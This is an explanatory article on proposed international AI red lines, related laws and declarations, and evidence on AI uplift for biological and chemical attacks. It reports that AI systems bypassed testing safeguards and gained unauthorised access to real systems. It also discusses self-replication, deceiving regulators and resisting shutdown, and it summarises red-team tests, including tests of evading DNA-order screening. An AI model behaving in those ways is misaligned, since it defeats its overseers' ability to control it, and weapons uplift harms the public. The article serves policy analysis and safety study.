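# Catastrophic misuse and loss of control of AI: the outcomes that international red lines are meant to prevent

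## What AI red lines are and which catastrophes they name

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, whereas most rules on technology allow an activity under certain conditions. Advocates want governments to agree on these prohibitions internationally so that companies cannot escape them by moving to another country. They argue that the prohibitions are needed to prevent catastrophes, chiefly attacks that AI makes possible and advanced systems that humans can no longer direct or stop. Scientists from China and the West proposed a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, a civil-society campaign took up the idea in September 2025, and heads of government signed two texts about some of the same dangers in the autumn of 2026.

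Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of essential systems such as electricity and water, or the lasting loss of human self-government. The routes to it are broadly of two kinds, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot's help with a nerve agent. Loss of control is when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. A system is misaligned when it pursues a goal that conflicts with what the people responsible for it intend. If a misaligned system were able to resist correction, that would be enough for loss of control, even without malice.

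Both worries centre on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many of these systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps on their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can send an email, run a program or pay an invoice itself, whereas a chatbot relies on a person to act on its answer. An attacker can therefore use an agent for work that once needed a team, and an agent that goes wrong can do damage before anyone has read its output.

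### Uses, behaviours and outcomes

Advocates draw red lines around either uses or behaviours of AI. Red lines on uses bind the people who deploy or operate a system, while those on behaviours require the developer to build a system that will not cross the line even when instructed to. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by supporters of the idea on the OECD's AI policy website, uses surveillance as an example of both. A ban on the use would stop a police force from running mass surveillance in public spaces, even if its software could do it. A ban on the behaviour would require an AI agent to refuse to track the movements of a user's neighbours, even if the user only wants a safer street. The essay compares red lines to safeguards against meltdowns in nuclear plants, where the operator has to show in advance, with high confidence, that a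 meltdown will not happen.

Advocates of red lines use bans on AI behaviours to address misuse as well as loss of control. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 campaign, class help with weapons of mass destruction as a behaviour rather than a use, although the culprit would usually be a person. This makes sense because another rule about software will not deter someone ready to kill thousands with a pathogen, whereas a developer can be found and fined, and has engineers who can change the model.

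A red line differs from the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. A treaty clause against AI-made pandemics would be useless, because a breach would come to light only once people were dying. The line has to be drawn earlier, at something that a company or user does and that an inspector could in principle check. To prevent a pandemic, it might ban deploying AI systems that help people design pathogens. To prevent loss of control, it might ban systems that can copy themselves without human approval. Crossing a line need not cause a catastrophe, since a model could copy itself inside a laboratory and hurt nobody, and a disaster could also happen in a way that no line covers. There is dispute over whether anyone can draw and enforce such lines well enough.

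### From capability to catastrophe

Between the thing a red line forbids and the disaster it is meant to avert lies a chain of events. It has the same five links whether the danger is a pathogen, a cyberattack or an AI system out of control:

1. A capability exists. Some AI system can do a dangerous thing, such as guide an untrained person through the making of a pathogen.
2. Someone or something applies the capability to harm. In misuse that is a person, a group or a state. In loss of control it is the AI system itself.
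3. The harm spreads beyond the place or the machine where it began.
4. The response fails. Vaccines come too late, engineers cannot restore the grid, or nobody manages to shut the system down.
5. Recovery becomes impossible. Survivors cannot rebuild what they lost, or whoever holds power afterwards can prevent their own replacement.

All five links must hold for the catastrophe to happen, so evidence for one link is not evidence for the catastrophe. If a model gives expert advice on viruses in a test, that is evidence of the capability, but it does not show whether anyone will act on the advice, whether the virus would spread or whether health services would cope. The need for all five links also supports the case for red lines, because a red line only has to break one of them early enough.

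A precursor is a capability or event that people can observe before a catastrophe in time to act, such as the first model to pass a test of pathogen design. Irreversible harm is harm that is impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo. Its worst form is lock-in, as when a regime gains the means to prevent its own replacement. Campaigners rely heavily on irreversibility in their arguments, and their reasons for expecting it need to be examined separately.

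### The scientists' lists and the companies' pledge

The Beijing list came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell began in October 2023. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and attributed them to misuse and loss of control. They then proposed five red lines:

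- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban extends to building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
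- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The line on self-improvement is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The line on deception protects the other four, because although deceiving a regulator does not itself kill anyone, no one could check whether a system complied with the other lines if it could deceive regulators reliably. All five are behavioural lines, and three of them concern loss of control.

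*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the signatory list kept by the research organisation FAR.AI, shows that Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed the statement. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to admit AI products to their markets only from countries whose rules met a global standard. They had no power to impose these measures, but they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, FAR.AI's account of the meeting. That is the organisers' own impression, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

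Six months later, from 6 to 8 September 2024, the group met again to work out enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), also from FAR.AI, reports that governance scholars such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University took part alongside the computer scientists in Venice. IDAIS's resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets no new red lines. The participants named loss of human control and malicious use as the sources of catastrophe and proposed that developers demonstrate to their national authorities that a system will not cross lines such as those from Beijing. Their main addition was the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. A developer would need only limited testing below the threshold, but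 above it would have to give the authorities a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Intervention would therefore begin when a model reaches that level of capability, before anyone has applied it.

Between the two meetings, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a related promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, and others from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework stating when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system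 at all" if they could not keep risks below that threshold. More organisations joined later, according to an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the OECD-hosted essay puts the total at 20 technology organisations.

The Seoul pledge is the closest frontier developers have come to jointly signing a red line. But it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds with outside advice, so two firms could keep the pledge and still stop at quite different points. Governments at the same summit were more tentative. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, but they did not set any.

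### The Global Call and its example red lines

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed it at launch, and over 300 people and 90 organisations now do. Supporters include 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award recipients, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A few signatories work at companies that the red lines would bind, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton.

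The Call lists a much broader set of dangers than the scientists in Beijing did: engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of individuals including children, threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. Its signatories add that meaningful human control over AI will become harder to exert in the coming years. They ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

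The organisers write that the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific red lines and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. The organisers do offer ten examples, six on uses of AI and four on AI behaviours.

| Kind | Subject | What the example would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command and control | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI |
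| Use | Lethal autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
| Use | Mass surveillance | AI for social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Use | Human impersonation | Systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human |
| Use | Children's safety | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
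| Use | Superhuman persuasion | Systems that out-persuade human experts, when someone uses them to manipulate large populations |
| Behaviour | Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help develop such weapons or that violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
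| Behaviour | Termination | Systems that humans cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them |

None of the ten examples covers mass unemployment, which the signatories name as a danger. The omission is probably deliberate, because unemployment would come from millions of lawful decisions to buy software, and it is hard to say which of them a prohibition would forbid. The termination example is unusual in another way. It applies at the fourth link of the chain, since it protects the ability to respond and assumes that control may already have been lost.

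The organisers report that six workshops in five countries since the launch have each produced the same six areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They see this as potential convergence, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because most people who attend a workshop on red lines have already read the lists in circulation.

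One such discussion left a detailed record. On 4 December 2025 The Future Society brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London for a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, its annual meeting on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their concerns into seven domains:

- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
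- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which specialists abbreviate to CBRN
- cyber-offensive capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

Participants signed nothing, and the organisers say the red lines discussed did not have the full consensus of the room. The record is useful because the participants were specific. On loss of control, they discussed banning systems that update their own trained parameters in real time, and denying advanced models access to large financial services and to the hardware the models run on. On infrastructure, the proposal was that AI may recommend an action on a power grid but never execute one without a human. On weapons, they worried about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful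 task compared with other tools such as web search. They also acknowledged that any limit on self-improvement will look arbitrary, because AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems.

### What governments signed in 2026

By mid-2026 the scientists had turned to nearer dangers. In June, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported on the fifth IDAIS meeting. Participants warned that non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse was not far behind. They now listed loss of control among the broader challenges ahead, and said the trouble in cyberspace should serve as a warning for these.

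On 21 September 2026, heads of government issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. The leaders cited recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They did not mention weapons of mass destruction by name.

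They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". These thresholds are close to the Venice scientists' early-warning threshold, but crossing one would lead to a meeting of states.

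Seven weeks later, on 9 November, a smaller group signed a longer text in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists as signatories nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google did not sign. The declaration names the same dangers as the Beijing list in drier language: misuse "including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control.

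Signatories commit to building a common framework for testing frontier models and publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers will keep fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control during training, during internal use and after release. Governments and companies see value in sharing information on serious incidents and "precursor signals of serious harm". The developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, but they want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models. Anyone can copy, alter and run the trained parameters of these models, and a developer's shutdown mechanism cannot stop a copy on someone else's computer.

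Most of this would improve the response to trouble by helping people notice it sooner and stop it faster. Neither the declaration nor the September call contains a prohibition. The Global Call had asked for an agreement on prohibitions by the end of 2026, but no such agreement was reached in Paris, seven weeks before that deadline.

### Catastrophe as a legal term

Legislators have had to be more exact than diplomats. California enacted the first of the American definitions in September 2025. Under State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

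- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- engages, with no meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The figure of 50 includes serious injuries as well as deaths, though summaries sometimes omit the injuries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), for instance, gives the figure as 50 or more deaths. California also excludes some harms. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model working with other software where the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion for public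 information writes the concept of uplift into law, since the model has to add something to what is already publicly available. The exclusion for the federal government leaves one possible misuser of AI outside the definition, as long as it acts lawfully.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses nearly the same definition as California's act. The version the governor signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The governor signed an amendment replacing that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition as California's. The bill text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)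 Act*, has the same figures, three kinds of conduct and exclusions. Under the New York text, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property, so if a cyberattack wiped billions off a company's stock, that loss would not count toward the threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Both laws require large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law forbids developers to build or release a model on the grounds that its catastrophic risk is too high.

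These thresholds are far lower than what the campaigners mean by catastrophe. An explosion at one chemical works could seriously injure more than 50 people. A low threshold is useful in a reporting law because it covers events that are still only precursors. The requirement of a single incident is a bigger problem, because a gradual loss of human control, spread over years and thousands of small decisions, might never qualify. The loss of self-government might not qualify either, unless people died or property was destroyed along the way.

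The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, dated July 2025, covers systemic risks, which the European Commission describes as risks from the most advanced models. It sets no minimum number of deaths. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that early drafts included fundamental rights on the main list but the drafters removed them.

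The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In one respect it is closer to a red line than the American laws, because signatories must decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. As in Seoul, each company makes that decision by its own criterion for how much systemic risk is acceptable.

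### Where the lists agree and where they differ

Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control appear in almost all of these texts, whether the drafters were scientists, campaigners, legislators or heads of government.

| Text | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Yes, as engineered pandemics | Only among the examples | Yes | Disinformation, manipulation, unemployment, human rights; surveillance and autonomous weapons among the examples |
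| The Future Society, Athens Roundtable, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation, children's safety, infrastructure, autonomous weapons, human rights |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026 | No | Yes, by AI systems themselves | Yes | None |
| *Paris Declaration*, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| California and New York | Yes | Yes, without human oversight | Yes | Serious crimes by a model without human oversight |
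| EU code, as CSET lists it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation, plus any other systemic risk that the provider finds |

The agreement between the seven lists is real, but it is weaker evidence than seven independent judgements would be, because many of the same people wrote, signed or advised on several of these texts. The drafters also do not always mean the same thing by the same word. The Californian and New York laws, for example, count a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. That clause would exclude an attack on a hospital in which a criminal gang closely directed an AI system, though the campaigners would surely want it covered.

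The differences depend on whether a red line is meant to prevent disasters of enormous scale or to prohibit conduct that is wrong however many people it affects. The production of child sexual abuse material falls under the second purpose. It is already happening, it harms children one at a time, and the case for banning it needs no long causal argument. Mass surveillance falls under both, because a government that watches everyone violates rights now and may also gain the means to entrench itself in power. The 2025 campaign attracted a wide coalition by including both purposes. The governments that signed in autumn 2026 kept to safety and security, and dropped the dangers to children, jobs and privacy from their texts.

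The lists also differ in who backs them. Scientists proposed five red lines in Beijing, campaigners offered ten examples and the experts in London discussed more, but none of these groups can impose a prohibition. Governments have imposed some to protect rights. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and some kinds of manipulation and biometric identification, according to the OECD-hosted essay, and all 193 UNESCO member states have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. For catastrophes, the closest parallel that the Global Call's organisers can cite is the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

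None of the lists in the table includes a small group using AI to seize control of a state, although this would be misuse and could permanently end self-government.

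## Biological and chemical attacks made easier by AI

Biological and chemical weapons have been too difficult for most people to make. Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would have needed years of training, a laboratory and probably willing colleagues. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most agents, now answer many of the questions that once required a specialist. How much easier this makes an attack depends on which part of the work was holding attackers back.

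### The stages of an attack

The stages of an attack are intent, planning, acquisition, production and release, followed by spread if the pathogen is contagious. AI helps much more with some stages than with others.

Very few people want to kill strangers in huge numbers, and there is little reason to think that language models make many more people want to. AI may still affect who carries out an attack, since someone who would have given up for lack of knowledge can now continue. Some groups with political aims hold back because a contagious pathogen may well spread to their own side.

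Language models are most useful for planning, because planning is largely reading and writing. In the system card published with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, Anthropic describes a red-teaming exercise in which specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence played the attacker. They found the model very strong at choosing scenarios and at logistics, and reliable for reviewing the literature. It also got quantities wrong by a factor of about ten, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught such mistakes more often, while others carried them into their plans.

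The attacker then needs materials, equipment and somewhere private to work. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests, so Anthropic also tests whether its models can design orders that would evade this screening. Mythos 5.1 met all of the test's criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

Producing a weapon takes physical work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by watching and doing. A model can help diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, but somebody still has to handle the cells, keep everything sterile and notice when a culture looks unhealthy. Automated laboratories could eventually do some of this work, but an attacker would have to own one or deceive the people who run it.

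A release can fail even when the weapon itself is sound, and an attacker cannot rehearse it without risking discovery. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which five teams of three non-experts used Claude Mythos 5 to draw up catastrophic biological scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the most in delivery and dissemination and the least in acquisition and production. Reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one, so the teams' reports of uplift are weak evidence that they could have carried out an attack.

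Once a known pathogen has been released, its spread depends on its biology, how people mix and how many are immune. AI advice to the attacker does not change these factors, but health authorities can still trace contacts, isolate patients and vaccinate. AI might change the spread if it had helped someone alter the pathogen before release, which is much harder than copying a known one.

### Why a chemical attack stays local

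A toxic gas thins out as it drifts, so poisoning twice as many people takes roughly twice as much gas, delivered to more places. A contagious pathogen multiplies inside its victims, so the size of an outbreak depends mainly on how many others each infected person infects. If that number stays at two, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. If it is 0.8, a release that infects 100 people dies out after about 500 cases in all.

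According to Montague (2023), many biological weapons can spread from person to person, which no other weapons can do. Anthrax is an exception. Montague notes that weapon makers have deliberately chosen or engineered pathogens that do not spread because they are easier to control. The harm such a weapon can do is limited by how it is delivered, so it belongs with chemical weapons in estimates of catastrophic harm.

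In the best-known chemical attack by terrorists, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. That toll would probably pass the threshold in California's law, but it is far below what the campaigners fear. A group could kill far more people with far more gas, but it would have to make and deliver all of it.

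In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty against these weapons, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a temporary working group under its Scientific Advisory Board. The group had already issued reports on three meetings. According to OPCW slides from April 2026, its task was to establish what people can now do with AI that they could not do before, including opportunities as well as risks. One of its four subgroups covered prediction, synthesis and production, the topics most relevant to an attacker. The other three covered the quality and protection of data, combining data from different sources, and simulation and training. The group also considered how to recognise misuse and which AI tools the OPCW could adopt for its own work.

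In June, Anthropic's chemical red-teamers rated the help from Mythos 5 at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the median rating in biology. In a separate exercise, participants with doctorates but no expertise in the field judged that the model had made up for some of the expertise they lacked. Their plans looked plausible on paper but relied on unvalidated physics, and the model could not solve the problems of making larger quantities. Three months later, three chemists rated Mythos 5.1. Two rated it on a par with a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it zero, meaning it provided nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Because there were so few raters and they disagreed so much, these scores support only a loose conclusion about chemical weapons.

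### More attackers or worse weapons

People who warn about AI and biology make two claims that need different evidence. One is that AI lets more people do what experts can already do, and the other is that it lets experts make weapons more dangerous than any that have existed before.

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

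Wider access is dangerous because small individual risks add up. Suppose that N people are capable of an attack and that each has a yearly chance p of carrying one out successfully. If they act independently, the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)^(10N). With p at one in a million, that chance is about 1% for 1,000 capable people. If AI raises their number to 10,000 and p stays the same, it rises to about 9.5%.

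These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows p, and because it is multiplied by N, a tenfold error in p matters about as much as a tenfold error in the number of people. The most important assumption is that the 9,000 newcomers are, on average, as dangerous as the original 1,000. They could well be less dangerous, because someone who depends on a chatbot's instructions is more likely to fail than someone who has done the work for years. They could also be more dangerous, because long training tends to filter out unstable or impatient people and gives the rest careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. The result depends heavily on which effect is stronger.

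| Capable people | Yearly chance of a successful attack, per person | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1,000 plus 9,000 newcomers | 1 in a million; newcomers 1 in 10 million | 1.9% |
| 1,000 plus 9,000 newcomers | 1 in a million; newcomers 1 in 100,000 | 60% |

Studies of uplift can inform only part of this calculation, because they test whether AI makes a novice more likely to succeed at a task but don't measure how many novices would want to attack anyone. The calculation also counts attacks of any size, from a failed epidemic with a dozen victims to a pandemic.

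### Tests on paper and a trial in the laboratory

Language models overtook most specialists on written tests some time ago. The non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and failed experiments, often with an image to interpret. Expert virologists average 22.1%. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5, all 2026 models.

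Other developers' models score nearly as high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers 13 models on the same test. Beam, the model it introduces, scored 52%, tying with DeepSeek V4 Pro for third place. The report puts the experts' average at 21.1%, a percentage point lower than Anthropic's figure. On a companion test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for the experts.

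These results show that the models have the knowledge, but two studies from February 2026 reached very different conclusions about whether a beginner can use it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with language models and the internet were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have.

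The other study took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. The participants' only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use language models. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

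Half of the participants could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The main measure was how many people in each group completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

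The models did help with some of the work. In the assisted group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Assisted participants were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Assembling DNA went badly because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

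Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Multiplying each of the 1,000 people's chances in the earlier calculation by 1.4 would raise the ten-year risk from 1% to 1.4%.

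The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups. Active Site had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the assisted group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials in secret or combine the separate tasks into one project, which made their work easier than a real amateur's would be. However, they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home, which made it harder.

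The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. These models are now roughly a year and a half old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. The trial remains the best evidence on novices because earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or covered short tasks, and no comparable trial has tested the models of 2026.

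### The argument that hands-on skill is the real barrier

Sceptics can cite the case of Aum Shinrikyo, which fits the trial fairly well. The cult had money, trained scientists, its own facilities and several years largely free of police interference. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have died from these attacks. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain that is harmless to people. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, but it had trouble producing them, and the sarin it released in Tokyo was impure.

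The Soviet Union did make biological weapons, on a vast scale and in breach of the treaty it had signed in 1972. This took decades, a network of institutes and tens of thousands of staff. Even then, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. If a superpower needed all this and a rich cult failed, the argument goes, a chatbot will not make the difference, because neither of them lacked textbook knowledge.

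The strongest part of this argument is that the Soviet programme is a poor guide to what a small group would need. The programme produced weapons in bulk for war, along with the missiles and stockpiles this requires, so its staff numbers are evidence of how many people it takes to build an arsenal. Someone with a contagious pathogen would need only enough to infect the first victims.

Aum is the better comparison, and it failed partly because its members lacked knowledge. They did not realise, at least not in time, that their anthrax could not hurt anyone, and a competent adviser might have told them. The virology tests measure the ability to work out why an experiment is failing, and current models score more than twice as high on them as the average virologist. Aum's scientists could also have used such advice far better than the undergraduates in Active Site's trial, who often could not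 tell when a model was wrong. The trial therefore has little bearing on how much AI would help a group like Aum.

The trial also suggests that a lack of hands-on skill is a smaller obstacle than many specialists supposed. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Five people with no AI and no teacher finished all three core tasks in eight weeks. Time and persistence can evidently replace some training, but these five worked in a proper laboratory with a harmless virus, so their success does not show that one novice in fifteen could make a pathogen.

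The objection is strongest on materials. An attacker cannot get a controlled pathogen from a model or through persistence alone, and acquisition was one of the two stages where the non-expert teams found Mythos 5 least helpful. On present evidence, AI gives little help to complete beginners working alone. It probably helps people with some training and access to a laboratory more, though there are fewer of them and trials in real laboratories have mostly tested novices.

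### Whether AI can help experts make something worse

There is less evidence that AI would let experts build more dangerous weapons, because nobody can responsibly run the decisive experiment. In one of the substitute tests Anthropic uses, a model receives measurements from a set of unfamiliar RNA sequences and must predict how others will perform and design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 matches the best of them, but regards this skill as necessary and far from sufficient for designing new biological weapons.

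The models fall short in open-ended research. Biologists on the red team gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None of the experts has yet given any model a 4, the score for insight that only a few people in the world could offer. The testers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely came up with anything new and kept returning to the same design whatever they asked. It also made over-optimistic plans and revised them only when someone objected. Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach CB-2.

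The company's exercises on harmless problems suggest a narrower gap. In June it paired six biologists with people skilled in using language models, and asked each pair to devise a defence for rice against an engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs that had one. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and graders thought the work would have taken a typical team more than 70 working days without AI.

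In the September version of the exercise, with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists instead came out slightly ahead because they noticed technical trade-offs that the model had not flagged. With only five or six pairs in each exercise, neither result is strong evidence.

Results for a newer model are only slightly different. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes teams working on one problem about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. Most participants thought they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model, but no report has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents regularly, agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold. He complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed it, and doubts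 that the company's methods would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

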